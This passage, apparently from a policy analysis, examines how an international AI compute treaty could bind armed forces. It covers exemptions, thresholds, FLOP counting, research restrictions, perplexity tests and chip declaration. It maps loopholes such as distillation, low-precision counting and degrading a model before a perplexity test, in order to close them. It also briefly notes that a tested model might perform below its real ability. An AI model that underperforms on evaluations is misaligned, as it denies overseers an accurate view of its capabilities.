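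General wording that doesn't mention military programmes is easier to sign. Ministers don't have to announce that they have put the army under foreign inspection, and opponents in a legislature have no single phrase to attack. But it is easier partly because governments can read the same words differently, and they would disagree openly at the first request to inspect a base. A government that refuses to accept the word "military" in the text may well intend to argue later that its military runs are exempt. The other parties should find that out before they stop their own programmes.

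The better technique is to combine a general rule with a list. The clause first states that the limit applies whatever the purpose of a run and whoever conducts it. It then names armed forces, intelligence services and contractors after the word "including", so that the names illustrate the rule without limiting it. A list alone would be risky, because a text that mentioned only "armed forces" might miss a civilian intelligence agency.

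A withdrawal clause also makes an implied exception harder to defend. Finke notes that the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let a party withdraw if it disclosed the extraordinary events behind its decision. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, while Miotti's treaty requires six. A government that fears for its security can then give notice, explain its reasons and keep to the limit until the notice period ends. This makes it hard to argue that the government also had an unwritten right to exceed the limit while remaining in the treaty.

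If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw only with the consent of all parties or in narrow circumstances, such as a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke's example of such a change is a non-member with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. A defence ministry facing such a rival might prefer to breach the treaty secretly rather than go through a long legal argument over withdrawal.

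States can also try to exempt themselves through a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes part of a treaty for the state that makes it. A state may attach one unless the treaty forbids it, as long as the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose. Governments would argue about whether a reservation for the armed forces met that condition. The CTBT avoids this dispute by forbidding reservations to its articles, and a compute treaty needs the same provision.

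### Contractors, foreign sites and joint projects

The simplest case is a ministry that trains a model on its own computers at home. But a private company may do the work instead. In the United States, for example, contractors operate several government-owned weapons laboratories, and a company might train a model for an army on the company's own chips. Under the MIRI draft, the company is an entity within the state's jurisdiction, so the state has to stop the run. If the state directed the work, the International Law Commission's rules would also make the run the state's own act. Coverage is less certain if a ministry pays a foreign company to train a model abroad and then denies that it "conducted" the run. The words "commission" and "finance" would cover that case.

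An army could also use a data centre in a non-member state. The MIRI draft's promise not to conduct a run has no territorial limit, so it would cover the army's runs there. However, the duty to declare chips applies only to covered chip clusters within the party's jurisdiction, so the agency might have no inspectors at the foreign site. The draft does discourage the arrangement, because exports of AI chips to non-members would normally be refused.

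It is unclear whether "within its jurisdiction" covers a state's own companies when they train abroad. The CTBT requires each state to prohibit its nationals from carrying out nuclear explosions anywhere, but that clause covers only individuals. Copying it would leave out companies, which do most frontier training, so the AI clause should extend to companies incorporated under the state's law.

The reverse case is a foreign army renting chips inside a member state. The chips are within the member's jurisdiction, but the customer may not be. Scher and colleagues say in their notes on the draft that the agency would monitor such chips even when a non-member uses them remotely. The scope clause can cover this case by forbidding members to host a prohibited run for anyone.

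An overseas military base raises a similar problem, because one state owns the territory and another controls the buildings. Article I of the MIRI draft covers development within the parties' "borders and jurisdictions". The CTBT's wording includes places under a state's control, which would make it harder for the two governments to pass responsibility to each other.

Two allies might each contribute less compute than the threshold to one shared model. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a computational process and doesn't mention who pays for it, so the combined total presumably counts. Stating this explicitly would be safer, as would covering a run that one army starts and another continues.

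If one of the allies is not a member, the treaty must also specify how much the member may help it. Article I requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in non-member states. According to MIRI's summary, this does not oblige members to enforce the ban on non-members. Scher and colleagues wrote this duty in place of the NPT's promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" others, which they considered too weak by itself, but a compute treaty can contain both the duty and the promise. Article I also bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. That may cover a member that lends engineers, chips or money to an ally's run, but an express ban on assistance would be clearer.

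### How permissions bring purpose back

A rule that covers everyone can still depend on purpose if the agency grants permissions by purpose, as Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft allows for fields such as medical technology. The agency can also presume approval for runs between the monitored and strict thresholds, and its head can add other activities that seem safe. Article IV(4) does not exclude military applicants, so an army could apply to train software for a self-driving supply truck, and much of that software could also steer an armed vehicle.

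Because "medical technology" describes a use, inspectors would again have to judge what a model is for. It would be better for them to check properties of the run, such as the kinds of training data, the outputs the model can produce and its test results during training. A model trained only on road images and steering commands has no obvious way to learn to write malware, whether it drives civilian or military trucks. The permission should lapse if anyone trains the model on other kinds of data. The MIRI draft already uses a technical criterion elsewhere, in its list of approved training techniques for runs above the monitored threshold.

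Another version of Article IV appears on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting superintelligence. It requires a two-thirds vote of the agency's council for these exceptions, whereas the MIRI draft gives each council member a veto. For declared runs below the strict threshold, this version treats 30 days without a reply as approval, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. That is risky for classified runs, because a ministry could delay the inspectors' security clearances and then claim approval by default if the agency forgot to extend the deadline. For such runs, the 30 days should start only when inspectors have seen the whole file.

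On the other hand, this version gives armies more confidentiality. The agency would keep information about a declared run to itself unless it found a violation, whereas under the MIRI draft it would share the information with the United States and China. A defence ministry would probably find this version easier to accept, though its rivals would have to trust the agency more.

### An exempt international laboratory

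Some proposals exempt an institution instead of an activity. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory, MAGIC, for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The laboratory would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a compute cap. Member states would order cloud companies to block anyone else's runs above the cap.

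Hausenloy and colleagues want someone to watch the whole training run and be able to stop it, because a system may become dangerous during training. They think this requires a single controlled facility, cut off from the internet and guarded like a nuclear weapons system. The members would share the benefits, so states without leading AI companies would have a reason to join.

This exemption depends on who conducts the run, so it creates some of the same problems as an exemption for defence. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the laboratory to begin with scientific tools and perhaps move on to general systems that member states could deploy. A member could deploy those systems in its armed forces. If the treaty exempted any "multinational laboratory", a military alliance could also set one up. The problem is worse in *Taking control* (2023), a related policy paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil,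 because MAGIC would also enforce the global compute cap from which it alone is exempt.

Miotti's treaty is ambiguous on this point. It doesn't mention MAGIC, but it makes the future agency responsible for research on "highly powerful" AI systems. It also allows lifting the cap if the agency finds compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But the states have promised to prohibit all development above the cap, so it is unclear whether the agency's host state could let it exceed the cap to gather that evidence.

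Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption from the compute cap for an international research institute. The objection can be put as a dilemma. If the cap is low enough that runs somewhat above it are still safe, governments will ask why their own urgent projects, including military ones, can't exceed it too. If runs above the cap may be uncontrollable, an international laboratory may be unable to control them either.

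Hausenloy and colleagues reply that their laboratory would begin with systems at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. It would look for designs that people can understand and keep within limits, rather than simply build larger models. It would move to more capable systems only after proving the earlier ones safe, and with no competitors it would have no reason to hurry.

This reply addresses the worry about a race better than the worry about control. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs, and they warn that some of the laboratory's methods, if made public, could make the largest existing models much more capable. At most, the reply supports permitting a design that has already been shown to be safe. The agency could permit that design at any site that met the same conditions, so it would not need to exempt a particular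 institution.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a compromise in a treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge. A joint laboratory could train models above the limit that applies to everyone else, but not above a second limit that applies to all. This narrows the exemption, but the dilemma remains for runs between the two limits. Negotiators who still want an exempt laboratory should at least name it in the treaty, let a separate body inspect it, and decide in advance whether members' armed forces may use its models.

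### Compute rules that stop at defence or at companies

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models above its compute threshold, but two features of the Act leave most military training outside these duties. The duties apply to providers that place models on the EU market, which a ministry training a model for its own use does not do. Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so the exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies.

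The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and to an army remains under the Act, and a military system comes under it if someone later uses it for civilian purposes. The EU's legislators had limited room to regulate national security because the EU's founding treaties make it the sole responsibility of each member state. The exclusion does not rest on a finding that military AI is safe. States negotiating a new treaty are free of that constraint and can agree to limits on their own armed forces. The Act is therefore weak evidence that an AI treaty must exempt defence, though governments will probably cite it.

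Other proposals do not clearly cover military programmes. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international body to certify how states regulate AI. The plan includes a compute threshold, but its title restricts it to "civilian AI". The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) wants a narrow set of binding rules for systems above a threshold of compute and capability, modelled on the banking standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The rules would address loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. A government could read "military harm" as referring only to other people's weapons, which would leave its own military developers outside the rules. A drafter therefore has to state separately which harms justify the rules and which developers must obey them.

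Rules written for companies may not cover a government's own training runs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation for frontier laboratories, with outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Such a law would restrain a defence ministry's training only if it also applied to the ministry and gave another authority the power to stop it. General wording may not be enough in domestic law. In Britain, for example, a statute binds the Crown, which includes government departments, only if it says so or necessarily implies it. A state could therefore accept a treaty that covers its army and then pass a domestic law that leaves the army out.

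### An illustrative clause and a checklist

The following clause is only an illustration. It uses the thresholds and the agency defined elsewhere in a treaty.

> 1. No Party shall conduct, commission, finance, host or assist a training run above the strict threshold anywhere.
> 2. Each Party shall prohibit and prevent such runs by anyone in any place under its jurisdiction or control, and such runs anywhere by its nationals and by companies incorporated under its law.
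> 3. Each Party shall report to the agency any run above the monitored threshold that the Party or anyone described in paragraph 2 intends to conduct, and shall ensure that the run does not begin without the agency's approval.
> 4. This Article applies in peace and in armed conflict, whatever the purpose of the run and whoever conducts it, including armed forces, intelligence services, contractors and international organisations. No Party may invoke national security, official secrecy or domestic law to justify a breach.
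> 5. All training compute used for one model counts towards one total, however many states, organisations, sites or stages of training contribute to it.
> 6. The agency may authorise a run above the strict threshold only on the basis of technical properties that its inspectors have verified, and not because of the developer's identity or stated purpose. The run remains under inspection, and the authorisation ends if those properties change.
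> 7. No Party may make a reservation to this Article.

A withdrawal clause would stand elsewhere in the treaty. Even with this wording, a drafter should check for several gaps:

- **Unfinished runs.** A ministry could start a very large run just before the treaty takes effect. The text needs a rule for runs already under way.
- **Models from outside.** The clause covers training, so an army could still obtain a large model from a non-member. A ban on acquiring and using new models above the threshold would close this gap.
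- **National law.** The domestic statute has to bind ministries and intelligence services by name, and an authority outside their chain of command has to enforce it.
- **Secrecy.** Employees who report a secret run need protection from prosecution under secrecy laws, including when they report it to the agency.
- **Transferred permissions.** A hospital might hold an authorisation and then give the model to an army. The authorisation should require the agency's consent to any transfer.
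- **Places that cannot easily sign.** Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates membership. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound and accept inspections, much as it does with nuclear safeguards.

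## Where to set the thresholds

The published proposals would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, and the highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest. The table below shows the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from the four plans in their comparison that give numbers, along with those in Miotti's 2023 treaty. The limits in the last column restrict how fast a set of chips may compute, regardless of the total amount of compute used.

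| Plan | Prohibits training above (FLOP) | Regulates or monitors training above (FLOP) | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 | None |
| Scher and colleagues, MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Regulation above 10^17 FLOP per second, prohibition above 10^19 |
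| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Extra checks above 10^18 FLOP per second, prohibition above 10^20 |

*A Narrow Path* is a 2025 plan by Miotti and others to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Its prohibition starts at a threshold 1,000 times higher than the one in Miotti's first treaty. Aguirre's upper speed limit, about 100,000 H100-equivalents, applies to running a model, not training it (*Keep the Future Human*, *Appendixes*). Bilge's treaty would reserve training runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and set a further limit at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues supply both numbers.

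### Why the MIRI draft starts so low

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or even a system that could do AI research by itself. In a post explaining its choice of thresholds, MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues for braking. It doesn't think the leading models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wants the limit set below the compute used to train them because the dangerous level could be anywhere above that. It admits that even a limit of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble.

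The lower, monitored threshold was set at 10^22 FLOP for practical reasons. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless.

One reader of the post objected that officials may dismiss 10^24 FLOP as extreme, because the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk only from 10^25 and California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. The political problem is worse because those thresholds trigger duties such as reporting, while MIRI's triggers a ban. Another reader thought that superintelligence might need as little as 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a day. No agency could enforce a limit that low, so this reader would set the threshold according to what an agency can enforce.

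There is some precedent for a limit below what states already have. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. A compute limit would be milder in one way, since armed forces could keep the models they had already trained.

### Which models the limits would catch

Several well-known models from 2024 and 2025 are just above the MIRI draft's strict threshold. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10^24. Of the other prohibitions in the table, only Miotti's first would also ban these three models.

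Publicly funded institutions have trained models of this size too. The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023. It trained the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, which is about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the European Commission's rule of thumb. Apertus, a 2025 model from two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre, has the same size and amount of training data as the earlier worked example, so its estimate is also 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Armed forces rarely publish such figures, so outsiders can't say where classified models fall.

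The cost of a training run shows roughly which governments a limit would affect. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a run at Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP costs about a billion. Almost any defence ministry could afford a run that the MIRI draft prohibits, but only a few governments could afford one above Aguirre's limit. A treaty with the higher limit might be easier to sign because it would constrain fewer governments, but it would leave most military training untouched.

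The largest sites can now easily reach even the high limits. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had a capacity of 946 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which would give the site roughly 950,000 H100-equivalents, and newer chips do more computation with the same power. At half its peak speed, such a site would pass 10^24 FLOP in 36 minutes and 10^27 FLOP in about 25 days.

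An agency that monitored only large runs would also have a growing number to handle. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

### How to count the operations

The text has to define what counts towards a limit, starting with the number format. Chips can calculate with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 binary digits (bits), and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

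Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so a laboratory that trained in 16-bit numbers could claim that none of its work counted. Even if the agency converted operations in proportion to their bit length, a limit of 10^24 would allow 2 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits and 4 × 10^24 at 8 bits. The MIRI draft counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a laboratory can't lower its count by using fewer than 16 bits. A careful text would also count integer arithmetic, since chips can do part of the work in that form and a lawyer could argue that it isn't "floating-point".

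Repeated runs are harder to count. Suppose a laboratory trains ten versions of a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP each and keeps the best. Aguirre's rule leaves out trials that people discard by their own judgement, so the total would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP if staff chose the best version that way. The MIRI draft includes large searches over training settings in its definition of a training run, which would make the total 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the strict threshold. Aguirre's rule restricts ordinary trial and error less, but it requires an inspector to establish who rejected the other nine versions and why, which is much harder in a classified laboratory than counting everything.

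Developers also train new models on the output of old ones, a technique called distillation. Aguirre would count every computation that could have changed the new model's output, including the older model's training, and stop tracing back only where a person has significantly changed the material. Under this rule, a small model trained on the output of a 10^25 FLOP model would itself count as more than 10^25 FLOP. The MIRI draft doesn't specify whether the older model's compute counts. If it doesn't, an army could transfer much of a large public model's knowledge to a new model and stay below the limit. But Aguirre's rule is difficult to apply in full because so much online text now comes from AI. A drafter could limit the rule to output that the developer generated or commissioned for training, since generating it leaves a record at the data centre.

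Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and learns from a score, raises a similar question about whether to count the compute used to generate answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If a model generates ten answers of equal length and learns from one, it spends 20 operations per parameter on generation for every 6 on learning. A rule that counted only the learning would miss about three quarters of the compute. The MIRI draft's definition covers any process that optimises parameters and names reinforcement learning and self-play, so it presumably includes generation, but the draft should make this explicit.

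An air force might train a model in thousands of simulated battles, with the simulator using most of the computation. Aguirre's principle would count the simulator's computation, while the MIRI draft is unclear. Excluding it seems reasonable if the simulator is ordinary physics software, but not if it contains other AI models, since the new model may learn from them much as it would by distillation.

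### Why a total needs a limit on speed

Anyone can reach any total by training for long enough. The time needed is

T = C / (u × S),

where C is the training compute, S the peak speed of the chips and u the share of that speed they reach. Scher and colleagues apply this to 16 H100s that work with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. Such a set reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The limit on unmonitored chips therefore does little to protect the monitored threshold, and MIRI accepts this. It protects the strict threshold by making a violation so slow that the agency has two years to hear about it.

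The same calculation can test other pairs of thresholds. *A Narrow Path* regulates clusters above 10^17 FLOP per second and training above 10^25 FLOP. A cluster just below the speed limit, running at half its peak speed, would take more than six years to reach that total. Aguirre's plan sets the speed limit at 10^18 FLOP per second, which reduces the time to less than eight months. Under that plan, a government with a secret cluster of about 1,000 H100-equivalents could pass the registration level between two annual inspections.

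Several small clusters can also share the work. Ten sets of 16 H100s that worked together perfectly would reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks. A speed limit therefore has to apply to chips that work together as well as to chips in one room. The MIRI draft's definition of a covered chip cluster is meant to do this.

Chips could also meter the computation they perform. Keep the Future Human describes hardware that allows a licensed amount of training, measured in FLOP for example, and then stops until an outside "governor" renews the permission. The treaty would then depend less on the ratio between total compute and computing speed. But a state that holds the chips has the time and engineers to tamper with them, so a drafter shouldn't rely on such meters alone for military sites.

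### How a threshold ages

The estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. If a capability needs C₀ today, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / 3^t.

For a treaty to stay equally strict, its training limit and its limit on unmonitored chips must both fall at that rate. The table applies that rate to the MIRI numbers and shows a tenfold yearly fall for comparison.

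| Years | Training limit, threefold fall | Chip limit, threefold fall | Training limit, tenfold fall | Chip limit, tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 | 10^23 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 | 10^22 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 | 10^20 | 0.0016 |

If the compute needed for a given training result falls threefold each year, a run that needs 10^24 FLOP now will need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and the agency would no longer be told about it unless the monitored threshold had also dropped. The chip limit would stop being workable sooner, because once it falls below one H100-equivalent, the agency would have to monitor powerful home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

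If the parties don't change the threshold, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP can produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is more than DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. MIRI allowed for part of this, since it imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. One of those years has now passed, so a drafter who copies 10^24 from MIRI's text in December 2026 is setting a limit about three times as permissive as it was in November 2025.

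The threefold rate is an average over past years, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' worth of progress. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a yearly fall much faster than threefold.

New figures from OpenAI support that suspicion. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI published its record of this loss on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used that record to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under the usual scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, the decline should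 have slowed.

This doesn't mean that the compute needed for a capability now falls seven times as fast, because both bigger training runs and better methods lower the loss, and the record covers only one company and one kind of text. But a drafter can no longer treat the threefold rate as the cautious assumption. It is safer to choose thresholds that would still work for a year or two at a tenfold rate, and the table suggests that a limit of 16 chips would not.

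### Restricting research, classified research included

A treaty can lower its limits as methods improve, or it can try to slow the improvement. Miotti's treaty relies on lowering the limits. Scher and colleagues want both, because lowering the limits eventually leads to searches for single chips. Article VIII of the MIRI draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training a model across scattered sites, on better AI chips, and on better ways to manufacture them.

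The agency's Research Controls division would classify this work as prohibited or controlled. States must not carry out, permit, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Controlled research may continue if the state monitors it and makes it available to the division for review. The draft doesn't restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial robots, unless it advances general abilities.

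All of this binds the state itself, so a defence laboratory would have to check each of its projects. It could keep training a model to recognise mines in sonar recordings. A navy might want to develop a way to train one general model across many ships, because the ships can't send all their data ashore. Article VIII restricts developing such a method, since it would also let someone build a large model outside monitored facilities. It would also restrict developing more efficient AI chips for drones.

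The review of controlled research would be the hardest part for a ministry to accept. Every party has a representative in the Research Controls division, and the draft doesn't say which of them may read a classified file. Read literally, the draft might require an American laboratory to show secret work to officials from dozens of states. The division could also place auditors from the United States and China inside organisations it considers high-risk. A drafter who wants military laboratories to comply should restrict classified files to a small staff with security clearance and let the other representatives see only the review's conclusion.

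Scher and colleagues offer a nuclear precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. This shows that a government can control research in a dangerous field, but not that it will share its own secret research with rivals, since the law was meant to keep such research from them.

Compliance with a research ban is also difficult to check, although there are relatively few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Interviews and job records might cover much of that group. But Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers, and that foreign intelligence services may be unable to see into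 military facilities.

A secret advance in training methods would weaken the limits, because the agency sets them according to the methods it knows. If a military laboratory found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would in effect be 10^25 for that army and still 10^24 for everyone else. The MIRI draft partly guards against this by restricting runs above the monitored threshold to techniques on an approved list, so inspectors who read the training code should notice an unfamiliar one. But nobody reads the code for runs below 10^22 FLOP, so the laboratory could develop its method there and keep it until its government left the treaty.

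Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and defend this restriction only because a compute limit would fail without it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work the question of how much time a ban would gain, and the answer is still unknown. The case for restricting defence research is weaker than the case for restricting published research, because publication spreads a method to everyone and is easy for an inspector to check. A treaty that could stop only open publication and company research might still considerably slow the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but its limits would need a wider margin for what armies might discover in secret.

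### Capability tests and perplexity

Because compute becomes a less reliable measure over time, some people would rather limit what models can do. Aguirre's plan sorts models by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer who expects a model to be strong in all three would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training. If the developer were a defence ministry, approval would depend on the ministry's own forecast of what the model could do. Aguirre keeps the compute cap as a backstop that applies whatever the forecast.

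On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when a company shows adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested defining the limits by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and equals e^L, where L is the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones.

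Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses, so a treaty limit on perplexity wouldn't become outdated in the same way. Developers can also forecast it before a large run by training small models and extrapolating from their results. But as MIRI pointed out in its post on thresholds, these forecasts hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same, and someone still has to work out which abilities correspond to a given perplexity.

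Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers can easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection matters a great deal for military models, because a laboratory could take a model within the perplexity limit and train it by trial and error to break into computer networks. The model would become far more dangerous without necessarily predicting text any better.

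Gaming the test would not take much skill either. A laboratory could make its model a little worse at predicting text before the test and undo the change afterwards. The score also depends on the test material, and OpenAI used its own code, which its competitors don't have. An agency would need a secret text that no developer had trained on. It would also have to measure the loss per character, because models divide text into tokens differently.

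These problems are worse when outsiders are not allowed to query the model. Capability tests and perplexity limits cannot work then, because both require running the model. An agency could still apply limits on operations and chips if inspectors can reach the site or its records. It can calculate the number of each from the hardware and its running time, without learning what information the model contains.

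If a ministry allows a little more access, perplexity becomes easier to use than a capability test. Inspectors could bring a sealed text to the site, watch the ministry's staff run the model on it, and leave with a single number. Testing whether the model can plan a cyberattack would reveal much more to the inspectors about the model, and to the ministry about what the inspectors fear. With either test, the inspectors would have to confirm that the model being tested was the one the ministry had trained, and the model might perform below its real ability.

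The MIRI draft gives tests a smaller role. Article XIII lets the agency evaluate models from declared runs, at its own facilities or at monitored sites, to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now yields. The agency then uses the results when it next revises the limits. A few faulty or missing tests would be tolerable because the agency can compare many models, and a ministry that withheld one classified model from testing would still be bound by the limit on compute.

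### Who may change a threshold, and how fast

Most plans let the agency revise the thresholds, with different checks on this power. In Miotti's treaty, the member states review the prohibition threshold at least once a year, and the future agency would adjust both thresholds. *Taking control* gives the power to MAGIC, the laboratory exempt from the limit. Aguirre would let the agency lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, but raise them only if that was safe, for instance because developers could prove their systems safe.

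Under the MIRI draft, the agency's technical staff propose threshold changes through the Director-General, and either the United States or China can veto them. The Director-General may also change a threshold immediately when waiting would be a security risk. That change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of those two states, approves it.

The emergency power suits sudden advances better than gradual ones. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it drops by less than 10 percent in 30 days, which is hardly enough to justify using the power. A new method as good as the transformer would justify it. A yearly review such as Miotti's can deal with gradual advances. The compute needed would fall by a factor of three between reviews, which is tolerable if the negotiators set the initial limit low enough to allow for it.

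The veto is a greater weakness. A fixed threshold becomes more permissive every year as algorithms improve, so a government that wants a looser limit only has to block each reduction. Its army would benefit from the better algorithms without breaking any rule. The treaty could reverse this by making the reductions automatic. The limits would fall threefold on a fixed date each year unless the Council agreed by consensus to keep them, and the technical staff could propose a faster reduction if tests or published research justified it. Governments that had slowed research would then have to convince each other of that before they could keep the limits where they were, which seems right given how hard secret research is to detect. The chip limit can't keep falling indefinitely, though. At this rate it would reach a single H100-equivalent after about two and a half years, and before then the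 parties would have to decide whether to monitor individual chips or rely on the research ban.

If thresholds fall over time, the text also needs a rule for runs in progress. Suppose an army has declared a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and is halfway through when the strict threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^23. Article IV of the MIRI draft requires a state that discovers a run above the thresholds to halt it until the agency approves. This seems to apply, but a ministry could argue that it already had approval. The text could let approved runs finish under the old limit within a fixed period, say three months, so that governments would not hesitate to declare long runs. Runs would still have to stop after an emergency reduction, because otherwise an army that learned of a coming reduction could get its largest runs approved just before it.

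## How to declare and consolidate AI chips, including those held by militaries

The agency can enforce a training limit on a defence ministry only if it knows where the ministry's chips are. Article V of the MIRI draft describes how governments would declare their chips and bring them into a limited number of facilities, and Article VI covers the tracking of new chips from the factory. Neither article makes an exception for armed forces, so a ministry would have to take the same steps as a company. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, seven include a register of chip locations, but only the MIRI draft includes chip consolidation.

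### Which chips a state must declare

The duty applies to covered chip clusters, which are sets of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit stops anyone from spreading a training run over small sets of slower chips with a lot of memory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on the same job.

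Two standard servers with eight H100s each are therefore exempt from the rule, but adding a third in the same building brings all three under it. A single GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer NVIDIA chips, is equivalent to roughly 180 H100s, far above the threshold. Scher and colleagues cite it as an example of a covered cluster, along with "every supercomputer".

Of the hardware to be declared, supercomputers matter most to armed forces. The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware that wasn't designed for AI but could be used for it. A ministry that bought a machine for weather forecasting or weapons physics would have to declare it if its chips could train an AI model.

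### The procedure in Article V

The clock starts when the agreement enters into force.

1. Within 120 days, the state sends the agency a register of its covered clusters. It lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where these exist, and the connections between them.
2. Within the same 120 days, the state brings the clusters into declared facilities. Inspectors check the inventories and accompany the transports.
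3. At least every 90 days, the state updates the register.
4. At least 14 days before it moves any AI chips, at home or abroad, the state notifies the agency. The agency must approve the transfer and may send inspectors to watch.
5. When a chip breaks or becomes surplus, the state treats it as a working chip until inspectors have supervised its destruction and the agency has a certificate. Nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission.

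The agency can also tell a state to use fewer sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, which is a rough guide to how many sites one inspectorate can handle. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any cluster within 12 hours, which would rule out some remote test ranges and any ship at sea.

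Several of these steps need extra wording before a defence ministry can follow them. The office that collects companies' reports may have no right to enter a weapons laboratory, so national law has to appoint an office that does. Chips in large machines also fail often, and a laboratory can't wait 14 days for each replacement. An annex could let the site keep a declared stock of spares and swap them in without notice, as long as the total number of chips stays the same.

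The emergency exception is more dangerous. A state that moves chips for "safety or security reasons" only has to notify the agency as soon as practicable, and a ministry can describe almost any move as a security matter. The text should require the state to bring the chips to a declared facility within a few days, where inspectors can count them.

### The timetable and its arithmetic

Article V sets the same deadline for every cluster, but an appendix to the draft starts with the largest, because they can break the training limits soonest and are easiest to find.

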